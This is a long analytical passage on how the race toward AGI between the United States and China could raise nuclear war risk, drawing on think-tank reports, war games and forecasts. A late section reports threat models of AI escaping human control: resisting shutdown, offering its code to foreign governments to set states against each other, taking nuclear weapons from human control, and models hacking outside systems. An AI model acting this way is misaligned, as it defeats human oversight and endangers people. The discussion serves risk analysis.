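Beijing spends heavily on the technology underlying AI. In 2024 it set up a fund of about $47 billion to invest in the chip industry over many years. An effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost China nearly $80 billion every year. This comparison leaves out spending by local governments and state banks, which outsiders struggle to add up, and any secret programme.

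China's decision to discourage companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is both near and decisive. In the summer of 2025, the United States had allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, which is weaker than Nvidia's best chips but still useful for AI. Chinese officials may have feared hidden weaknesses in American chips, or wanted to guarantee customers for Chinese manufacturers. Either way, they accepted less computing power now in return for more security or independence later, whereas a government that expected the race to finish in two years would have bought every chip it could get.

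Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download. Officials in Beijing could easily stop this if they thought those models were steps towards a decisive weapon.

All this fits the view that China is a "fast follower", which lets others pay for expensive first attempts and then copies what works. That strategy makes sense only if coming second is tolerable, which it wouldn't be if the first country to reach AGI could dominate the rest forever. But China may be following because it lacks the chips to lead, in which case it would act in much the same way whatever its government believed about AGI.

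*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers four interpretations of Chinese policy on whether China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. Chinese officials who share this view have reason to care more about adoption than about being first.

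Rendall and colleagues go further in rejecting the idea of a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they don't think China, at least in public, is obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and would benefit from policies designed to beat China. Rendall and colleagues warn that the story could still come true if it leads Beijing to conclude that China has to race.

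### Evidence that Beijing takes AGI more seriously

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that wants the United States to compete harder, argues the opposite in its *AGI Memo* (2025). It counts at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aim at AGI, including one at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which concentrates on basic research and training scientists. The memo treats such programmes as a sign of which government is better organised to benefit when AGI arrives, although investment in AI was almost nine times as high in the United States as in China. An openly declared goal shows that Chinese officials are willing to pay for research on AGI, but not that they expect a permanent winner. A government that expected one might have kept the goal quiet.

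There are also a few signs of secrecy. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, because officials feared they might reveal secrets or be detained there. This precaution has a drawback for China, since it cuts researchers off from colleagues and investors. But China restricts travel by many people with sensitive knowledge, and it did not stop the same companies from publishing their models.

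Chinese officials' warnings about advanced AI grew stronger in 2026. Gunitsky (2026) notes in *We're all going to die?* that in September the minister of state security wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, while the internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping the closed environments where companies test them. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

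The minister's warning is closer to a fear of defeat, because it concerns what a rival's AI could do to China. Even so, a cyberattack on power stations is a familiar kind of threat, and a country can recover from one. The Qiushi essay is harder to interpret. Taking an intelligence explosion seriously means accepting one of the main reasons to think that the first country to reach AGI could leave all others behind. But if nobody could control the resulting AI, there would be no prize to win. Whether the essay makes Beijing more likely to race or to seek limits depends on which of these ideas its readers adopt, and an essay is weaker evidence of a government's intentions than its actions are.

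In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. The talks are only weak evidence that the two governments don't see AGI as a decisive prize, because enemies who believe they are in a struggle for survival can also negotiate, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War.

### Russia and the other nuclear states

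Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". This is probably the plainest statement by any national leader that AI is a decisive prize, but Russia has done little to act on it. It has few advanced chips, and its leading AI companies are far behind those of the United States and China. It has spent heavily on new nuclear weapons, including some designed to get past American missile defences. Russia's spending so far suggests that its leaders worry about losing their nuclear deterrent to better interceptors, but not that they worry about losing a race to AGI.

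That could change even if Russia never joins the race. Russian leaders would have reason to fear American AI if they thought it was about to make their missile launchers easy to find. The first signs would appear in Russia's nuclear forces. For example, launchers might begin to spend more time away from their bases.

India's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, while an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost India roughly $16 billion a year. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, but the British government has no programme to build AGI.

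Table-top exercises offer a little evidence about France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The organisers chose this problem to help officials prepare for emerging risks, so it shows what experts thought European ministers should practise. It reveals little about how French leaders would react to an American or Chinese breakthrough, because the scenario involves no rival state about to gain a decisive lead.

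### How officials behave when an exercise supplies the belief

No government has clearly acted on the belief that AGI is a decisive prize, so exercises are the best available evidence of what officials might do if they came to hold it. RAND has run the largest series, called "Day After AGI". Girven, who works on the project, reports that policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders have spent more than 1,400 player hours on 52 runs of nine scenarios. Each run lasts two hours, so about 13 people play at a time. They play members of the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security, and RAND has someone act as the national security adviser and lead the discussion. The players have to recommend a response to the president.

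The scenarios vary widely. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which ten groups, with 119 participants in total, including senior government officials, dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped create. Others, such as Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, begin with different crises.

The scenario closest to a race is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025), the first study from the series, reports on it. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. That is about 1 percent of China's GDP, more than twice the share the United States spent on the Manhattan Project in a typical year. Then a leading American company announces that its system has passed a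 threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for help.

Players who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Others, who worried more about AI as a threat to humanity than about falling behind, were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

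This supports the link between B and A, the yearly chance that leaders who hold the belief will attack, but it does not give a value for A. "More aggressive" covers many things short of an attack, and the players often settled on more investment, looser energy rules, and giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. The same people might also have been hawkish about China whatever they thought of AGI, and might have found a first-mover advantage appealing because it supported what they already wanted to do.

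The players argued over whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the American company had built AGI. They also disagreed about how China getting there first would harm American security, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the advantage would last. These questions suggest that they did not already see AGI as a decisive prize. If real officials are similar, a government could enter a crisis with no settled view and adopt one within days, on the advice of whoever sounded most certain.

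A longer-running game called Intelligence Rising has produced more alarming results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years and finds that races are destabilising. Usually four teams play technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and the game's developers say that this concern has grown over time. Companies in the game tend to stress safety to governments but neglect it in private.

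Players in games about radically transformative AI know that it is coming, while real leaders would have to be persuaded. Nobody dies when a player orders an attack, and players may prefer an exciting ending. The games therefore probably exaggerate how often governments would use force. They still give reason not to assume that no sensible person would order an attack, since the players who did so were presumably sensible.

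Neither set of exercises reveals what Chinese leaders think. Americans playing the Chinese government can only act out their own idea of it.

### Half of the belief in each capital

To launch a preventive attack, leaders would have to believe both that AGI is a decisive prize and that their rival is about to win it. American leaders sometimes talk as if AGI is decisive, but they think they are ahead. Chinese leaders can see that they are behind, but they act as if second place were acceptable. Neither government holds both beliefs, which is probably the main reason the AI race has not yet produced a military crisis.

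This suggests a B of perhaps 0.1 at present, well below the 0.3 and 0.5 in the earlier examples. If the other factors stay the same, the higher estimate of the extra hazard falls from 2.5 percentage points a year to 0.5. It falls to less than 0.2 if we also use the lower chance of escalation derived from the expert survey. By the same reasoning, the approach window has not clearly opened for either government.

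Either government could, however, quickly come to treat AGI as a decisive prize. In Washington, that would take a Chinese model plainly better than any American one, which would end the assumption of a safe lead. In Beijing, it would take a demonstration that American AI could do something of obvious military importance, such as reliably tracking China's mobile missiles. Either event could have this effect without bringing AGI closer.

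If the Chinese government came to see AGI as a decisive prize, the change would probably show first in how it treated its own companies. The strongest sign would be an order to move scarce chips from many firms to a single laboratory, since that would damage profitable businesses for the sake of one project. Other signs would be a ban on publishing advanced models and a sudden willingness to buy any foreign chip on offer. In the United States, the equivalent signs would be security clearances for most researchers at the leading laboratories, a ban on selling their best models to the public, and an end to all sales of AI chips to China, regardless of what Nvidia offered to pay. Congress might also vote tens of billions of dollars for a government project to build AGI.

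A military alert soon after news of a breakthrough would be more serious than any of these. But a crisis over Taiwan could produce secrecy, emergency spending and an alert all at once, even if no one had changed their mind about AGI. Suppose each act was five times as likely from a government that saw AGI as a decisive prize as from one that did not. Two such acts, if they happened for separate reasons, would raise the estimated probability that the government held this view from 10 percent to 74 percent. If a single crisis caused both, the second would add very little evidence.

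Each government will look for the same signs in the other and could easily misread them. For example, the White House might one day take over an AI laboratory because the lab's models kept breaking into other people's computers, with no aim of beating China. The takeover would look to Chinese officials just like the start of a Manhattan Project.

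## How timelines, takeoff speed and leads change the peak

Neither Washington nor Beijing yet seems to believe both that AGI would give a decisive advantage and that its rival is about to build it. Progress in AI is most likely to change that. Forecasters argue mostly about when AGI will arrive, which determines when a peak in nuclear risk would come. The height of that peak would depend more on how far ahead one country is when AGI arrives and how fast AI improves afterwards.

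### Timelines

If AGI arrives early, governments have less time to prepare. A country may need new submarines to protect its nuclear forces against better sensors, and a new class of missile submarine can take more than a decade to design and build. An early date would be worst for China. If AGI arrived in 2029, China might still be expanding its arsenal and finishing its early-warning system, so its leaders would have more reason to fear a disarming strike than in 2040.

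A later arrival of AGI allows more preparation, but it may also prolong the fear, because the approach window opens when leaders come to believe that AGI is near, regardless of when it actually arrives. Suppose leaders become convinced in 2028. If AI's effect on the balance of power has settled by 2032, the window lasts four years. If AGI turns out to be much harder than they thought and that effect doesn't settle until 2045, the window could last 17 years. At one extra percentage point of risk a year, the four-year window would add 0.04 to the total hazard and the 17-year window would add 0.17.

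That comparison assumes that leaders would go on believing for 17 years in something that kept failing to happen, and most leaders probably wouldn't. If they had a one-in-five chance of losing the belief each year, they would be afraid for an average of 4.9 years in the longer window and 3.0 in the shorter one. The added hazards would then be 0.049 and 0.030, much closer together than before. A rival's steady progress could sustain the fear, but a late arrival probably lengthens the anxious period by less than the difference in dates.

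Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. That is a harder standard to meet than AGI as defined here, so AGI could come years earlier. Forecast dates have also moved earlier quickly in recent years, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

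None of these figures measures what presidents and generals expect. A president who listened mainly to AI companies might expect a crisis before the next election, while one who listened to the experts in the 2023 survey might leave the problem to a successor.

### What governs the speed of takeoff

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the speed of a takeoff depends heavily on its "generation time", which is how long AI takes to produce an improvement that helps it produce the next one. Generation times vary enormously. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, while a better way of training models takes months, and designing a successor to today's best chip-making machines could take decades.

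Ord illustrates the most extreme case with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers work on making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. Their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total time for an infinite number of doublings is only

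2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Nobody expects infinitely fast computers, but the example shows that this kind of growth requires the cycle time to shrink towards zero, quickly enough that the total time stays finite. If the cycles took 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total would grow without limit and runaway growth would never happen. Larger improvements in each cycle cannot make up for cycles that stay the same length. Many earlier models miss this because they treat improvement as continuous.

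Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a floor, since some steps need a minimum amount of time however clever the researcher. If each doubling in Solomonoff's example took at least three months, computers would be 32 times as fast after four years, and would become 16 times faster every year after that. A floor rules out the most extreme curve but still allows a takeoff fast enough to frighten a rival. Ord finds it plausible that once generation times reach the floor, each cycle would improve AI by a fixed proportion. Growth might then accelerate as AI took over the research, continue at a steady rate at machine speed, and eventually level off.

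Rendall and colleagues say that an evident intelligence explosion might lead a state to risk nuclear war, but governments would have trouble telling whether one was happening. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a true runaway. For example, monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent looks like proof of a runaway but also fits a curve that never runs away. Even the project's engineers might not be able to tell which they had, and a foreign intelligence service would have less information than they did.

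Leaders may not care whether progress runs away or speeds up by a constant factor. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up of the second kind would produce a decade of ordinary progress every year. A rival could recognise the speed-up from the results.

AI has so far automated only parts of AI research. Ord's examples include helping to write the code for new systems and running experiments to improve them. If AI did half of the work instantly, people would still have to do the other half, so research would go only twice as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to do at least 90 percent of the work, including many of the parts that are hardest to automate.

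### Whether a middling takeoff is the worst

A takeoff of medium speed may be more dangerous than a faster or slower one. Before a rival can attack, it has to notice what is happening, decide what to do and prepare, and it usually needs longer to protect its nuclear forces. If an attack takes six months to arrange and good countermeasures take five years, a three-month takeoff ends before the rival can do either. A two-year takeoff gives it 18 months in which it could attack, but far too little time to adapt. In a ten-year takeoff, the rival has its countermeasures halfway through, and power doesn't shift much in any single year.

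The claim about fast takeoffs is the weakest part of the argument. Leaders who expect a three-month takeoff have no reason to wait for it to begin. They can draw up plans and plant malicious software in a rival's data centres years ahead, and if they are frightened enough, they may act before the takeoff, when they have the least evidence. Winter-Levy also told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that a takeoff in a laboratory would not immediately change what armed forces could do, because they would still have to test the technology and update their doctrine. The surprised rival might therefore still have months in which to attack. A fast takeoff moves some of the danger earlier and some of it later, and removes less of it than claimed.

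The claim about slow takeoffs is sounder. In the earlier bargaining example, a loss of power caused a war when it happened in one year but not when it was spread over nine. But a slow takeoff also leaves more years for false alarms and ordinary bad luck. Ten years at one extra percentage point of risk add 0.10 to the total hazard, while one year at five extra points adds only 0.05, despite its higher peak. The single year would need more than ten extra points to be worse. Kreps and Brundage disagree about speed partly because of this trade-off.

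The argument that a middling takeoff is the most dangerous works only if adapting takes longer than preparing an attack. That is plausible for a country that depends on a few submarines, since malicious software takes much less time to prepare than a new submarine takes to build. It is less plausible for a country that can hide its mobile launchers with nets, decoys and tunnels. If those measures also took six months, the 18 dangerous months would mostly disappear. A middling takeoff is therefore probably the worst case for deliberate attacks on AI by a state that cannot adapt quickly. For wars that begin with a misread signal, how many years the tension lasts may matter more.

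Many experts expect a takeoff in the dangerous range. More than half of the participants in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering five fields. On a combined score that accounts for how hard each question is, the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model released in June with an American one from the previous December, a gap of six months, though the gap on cyber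 tasks was four months. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

These gaps are all between models that outsiders could test. Laboratories keep stronger models to themselves, so the real lead could be longer or shorter than these gaps.

Eight months may not sound like much, but a lead grows if the leading country's research speeds up first. Ord mentions this as one of the dangers of self-improving AI. With a constant speed-up, the calculation is simple:

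lead in months of ordinary progress = speed-up × months until the rival's research speeds up too

If one country's research became ten times faster eight months before its rival's did, that country would be 80 months ahead, measured at today's pace, by the time the rival reached the same speed. It would keep that lead until its own progress slowed. If both countries' AI then levelled off at the same point, the rival would catch up about eight months after the leader stopped. But Ord warns that different takeoffs might level off at different points, in which case the lead could last.

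A leading country's ability to reassure its rivals depends heavily on how long they expect its lead to last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It concludes that this would be very difficult if rivals were certain that American dominance was coming. It would be easier if they expected that dominance to be temporary, because they would need to trust American restraint only until the balance changed.

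### Large, small and misjudged leads

When one country has a large, obvious lead, false alarms are less common. The leader has little reason to attack because nobody is about to overtake it. But the lagging state can no longer hope to win the race, which was one of its best reasons for waiting. If it also thinks the lead will be permanent, its motive for a preventive attack is at its strongest and is based on good evidence.

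With a small lead, both sides can still hope to win, so neither has much reason to risk a war. They will probably race harder, but a state that expects to be behind for only a few months loses little by waiting. This holds only while AI research continues at its ordinary speed. At the start of a fast takeoff, a small lead is the most unsettling kind, because it could become very large before the other side caught up, and neither side would know beforehand which of them would benefit.

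Leads are also easy to misjudge. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American frontier instead of eight. CAISI's scores help explain the difference. On a published test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44 and 78.

Press reports add to the confusion about the AI gap between the US and China. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But a model can score almost as well as another while being many months behind, because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

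Underestimating the American lead can frighten the US government and reassure China's. American officials who trusted DeepSeek's figures would think China was two months from catching up. Chinese officials who trusted them might feel no urgency until American AI did something theirs could not. If research then became ten times faster, an eight-month lead would be worth 80 months of ordinary progress, not the 20 that DeepSeek's figures imply.

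A rival can also overestimate how much of a company's lead belongs to the company's government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts repeatedly linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power after its AlphaGo program beat the world's best players of the board game Go.

### When copying removes the motive to attack

Mueller's suggestion that China might prefer copying American AI to attacking it depends on whether copying keeps working. A lagging state can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or train its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee wants tougher action against copying, so it has some reason to emphasize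 the problem.

Other countries can benefit too, because anyone can download open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. Russia's AI companies are much further behind, but Russia can use open-weight models if it has enough chips to run them.

Copying removes the motive only if the copy arrives before the leader can make its advantage decisive, and if the copier has the chips to use it. At today's pace of research, a six-month-old copy is still useful. If research were ten times faster, that copy would be as outdated as a five-year-old one is today. A stolen model that could do AI research would be far more useful, because it would speed up the thief's research as far as the thief's supply of chips allowed.

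The leader can make copying harder. Distillation requires access to the model's answers, so a company can prevent it by keeping its best model for internal use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think developers might use AI to make their systems reliably secure, though AI could equally help the thieves. They add that operations less ambitious than stealing the weights could still substantially reduce a leader's lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and an American crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

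That is hardly more than CAISI's estimate for April, so the crackdown alone is unlikely to make Beijing desperate. A completely successful crackdown would be more dangerous, because it would remove one of China's reasons to be patient. But successful copying gives the leader a motive for sabotage, since it might decide that nothing else would preserve its monopoly. RAND's analysts already think that the state with a monopoly is the more likely attacker.

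### How the variables combine

At present the lead is small, copying at least partly works, and AI does only part of AI research. If this continued, the lagging state would have little reason to attack and there might be almost no peak, as in the last row of the table.

This situation may not last, because the three conditions depend on one another. If American research suddenly became ten times faster, the lead would grow, older copies would lose most of their value, and companies would have a strong reason to stop selling access to their best models. The situation could then move from the last row of the table to the second within a year or two.

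| When AGI arrives, and what leaders expect | Takeoff | Lead | Expected shape of the risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By about 2030, with leaders convinced only at the last moment | Months | Small | Low for years, then a short, sharp peak that may continue after arrival | A small lead becomes a large one before anyone has prepared |
| In the 2030s, as leaders expected | Two or three years | Large, visible and apparently permanent | The highest peak, lasting for most of the takeoff | The lagging state has time to attack but not to protect its forces |
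| After 2045, with leaders anxious long before | Ten years or more | Small, and changing hands | A low, broad rise that may add more risk in total than a sharp peak | Power shifts slowly, but there are many years in which to misread a rival |
| Much later than leaders expect | None for many years | Misjudged | Brief rises after each alarm, which become smaller as leaders lose the belief | Leaders react to reports of breakthroughs that have not happened |
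| In the 2030s, as leaders expected | Two or three years | Small, with copying still possible | Little or no peak | The lagging state expects to catch up |

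## Nuclear risk after transformative AI arrives

Nuclear risk can only peak if it later falls, and the arrival of AGI would not by itself lower it. The approach window lasts until AI's effect on the balance of power has settled, which could take many years or might never happen.

### From AGI to new weapons

AGI is software, and a country that has it still needs to build the sensors, weapons and factories that would change the military balance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates three stages. First, an AI system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Then people put it to use, and later it starts to change the economy or the balance of power on a large scale. A researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. The gaps between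 these stages were often long for earlier technologies, but capable AI might shorten them by helping with its own deployment.

Experts are unsure how soon technological progress would speed up dramatically after AI had outperformed people at every task. In a survey of researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the median answer was a 20 percent chance within two years and an 80 percent chance within 30.

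MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a faster change. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. But new power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, even without waiting for permits. In one of their examples, an automated factory can copy itself in two years, and three quarters of the factories are doing so at any time. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years and grows tenfold in about eight. They think doubling times of a few months are also possible. If the number doubled every six months, it would grow tenfold in 20 months. Growth would probably be slower at first. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe a first phase in which AI directs human workers,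 before machines can reproduce themselves.

During this lag, the state that is behind can still act, because its missiles work and its rival's new defences may be only plans. It also has better evidence and better targets than it had before AGI. It can spot a half-built interceptor factory by satellite, and destroying one could delay the leader by a year or more. The leader might also attack to preserve its monopoly. The yearly risk could therefore be highest after AGI has arrived, which fits Cotton-Barratt's version of the claim, in which the danger continues through takeoff, and counts against Kreps's version, in which the risk falls once AGI exists.

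One advantage of the lag is that it gives the weaker state time to copy the technology or to bargain. Whether the weaker state would use that time to attack depends largely on how it expects the contest to end.

### One state gains lasting dominance

Some people who expect a decisive advantage also expect it to last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their view that, beyond some point, the leader could keep or widen its lead indefinitely.

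The result might be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

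Nuclear war between states would be almost impossible under a singleton, because no other state would have the weapons or the independence to fight one. The ruling power might keep a few warheads or none. But before that point, its rivals would have to give up their arsenals, lose them in an attack, or see new defences make them useless. Each rival would expect its weapons to stop protecting it, and its last chance to threaten or use them would come just before they did. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force is risky when other states still have significant power. Of the possible outcomes, dominance by one power would therefore probably bring the sharpest peak in nuclear risk and then the largest fall.

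A country might avoid that confrontation by outgrowing everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the possibility that growth keeps accelerating after AGI, because a richer country can build more machines, which produce more wealth. Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its own output. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger bloc's share has risen to 86 percent. When the larger bloc has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 percent.

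To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading country needs more than half of world output at the start, since otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* estimates that AI could raise that to about 70 percent if it helped America as much as the Industrial Revolution helped Britain. The main obstacle is that other countries could copy the technology. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, and much of the new machinery would be abroad too, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. The essay tentatively concludes that a country could outgrow the world only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. A reader replying on LessWrong thinks leaks would become rare once AI had replaced the human researchers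 who know the secrets. On that view, even a small country could outgrow the world, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

Forethought sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, which is the question that matters most for nuclear risk. One country's economic dominance doesn't remove other countries' warheads. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons still help to deter an invasion. A China or Russia with 1 percent of world output could remain just as dangerous to attack until someone built a working defence.

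### Two or more states reach parity

If several states end up with similar AI, none of them has reason to fear that a rival will soon pull ahead. The motive for preventive attack fades, and ordinary deterrence resumes. Fearon's argument that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to one another even with AGI supports this prediction, as does the ease of copying AI. The yearly risk might return to roughly its level before the approach to transformative AI.

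Nuclear arsenals might grow after transformative AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an economy many times larger could build many times more nuclear weapons. Ten times today's world stockpile would be about 120,000 warheads, compared with a Cold War peak of roughly 70,000. Missile defence would give states a reason to build more, because a country whose rival can stop 90 percent of incoming missiles needs ten times as many to land the same number. MacAskill and Moorhouse think today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, but that much larger ones could. If the yearly chance of war fell to a fifth of its present level but a war killed ten times as many people, expected deaths per year would double.

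States are also unlikely to reach parity at the same time, and the period before they all have it is less stable than the period after. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a country that finished an effective missile defence first might feel pressure to strike before others built one too.

### The advantage keeps changing hands

Power may shift more than once before any settlement. If a century of technological progress happens in ten years, it could bring a series of new weapons and defences, and the state that leads in one may trail in the next. For example, the United States might reach AGI first and China might then overtake it in robots and factories. In that case, first Beijing and then Washington would have grounds to fear being overtaken. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to AGI and still win industrial dominance, since they may be able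 to invest more of their output in growth and ignore environmental rules.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the speed by imagining that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and nuclear close calls would have come more than once a year. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

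Suppose a century would normally bring ten shifts in military technology large enough to frighten a nuclear power, and each carries a 3 percent chance of nuclear war. They would add about 0.3 percentage points of risk a year if spread over 100 years, or 3 points a year if packed into ten. The chance that at least one leads to war is 26 percent either way, so faster change by itself only brings the risk forward. The total risk grows if each shift also becomes more dangerous because leaders have less time to understand it. If the chance of war per shift rose to 6 percent, for example, the total would rise to 46 percent.

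Rapid change could also give a losing state a reason to wait, since the next invention might restore its position. The deployment lag also helps, because if a weapon takes two years to build and something better appears every six months, states may never finish the weapon that would have disarmed a rival. The danger is greatest when states have time to use each advantage but lose it before it settles the contest.

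A government that couldn't tell which of its weapons would still work next year would probably build several kinds and keep more of them ready to launch, which would make accidents more likely. States might also come to rely less on nuclear weapons and more on new ones such as drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. With that shift, nuclear risk could fall while the danger of a catastrophic war rose. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to stay higher "for many years", but they include engineered diseases and drones as well as nuclear war.

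### Humans lose control of AI

Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself come to dominate the world order. They report that 40 percent of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI need not be superintelligent or capable of taking over.

Nuclear risk could rise sharply before an AI takeover. People would fear losing their advantage, the AI would expect them to try to shut it down, and each might have an incentive to strike first. A government could consider using nuclear weapons against data centres that it could not switch off, perhaps in another country. The AI might also set states against one another. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code to foreign governments and promise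 to help them dominate the world. But an AI that still depended on human power stations and chip factories would have a good reason to prevent a nuclear war.

A smaller loss of control could be dangerous too. OpenAI's models have already hacked into outside systems. If an escaped American model broke into a Chinese military network, Chinese leaders might mistake the intrusion for an American attack.

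An AI that took over would probably want to remove nuclear weapons from human control, because they would be among the few things that could still hurt it. The risk of nuclear war between states might then fall almost to zero and stay there, but people would no longer make the important decisions.

### Whether AI could make peace last

Better monitoring is one reason to hope for a more peaceful outcome. States forgo some mutually beneficial agreements because they cannot check whether the others are complying. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could help inspectors detect violations without exposing a country's other secrets.

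AI would be one of the hardest things to inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place it in an arms-control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are so entangled that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. A state would also have to prove that it had no hidden AI systems, and Patell and Guest say this might require tracking large amounts of computing power across its whole territory. Monitoring nuclear forces could also be dangerous because a system that could verify the position of every mobile launcher would give an attacker a list of targets.

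Arms control has usually been slow as well. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that 23 years passed between the first use of nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and 78 between the first large-scale use of chemical weapons and the convention that comprehensively banned them. The paper conjectures that governments will have less time with AI. If technology moved ten times as fast, 23 years of change would take about 2.3 years, but diplomats would still need to persuade their governments.

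AI might speed up the talks. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that tell each other their governments' secrets, work out a deal, report only the result and forget the rest. This would address private information, one of Fearon's two causes of war. But each government would have to trust that the other's delegate had forgotten what it learned, and that nobody had lied to it beforehand. The arrangement also wouldn't stop a state from breaking the deal once it became stronger.

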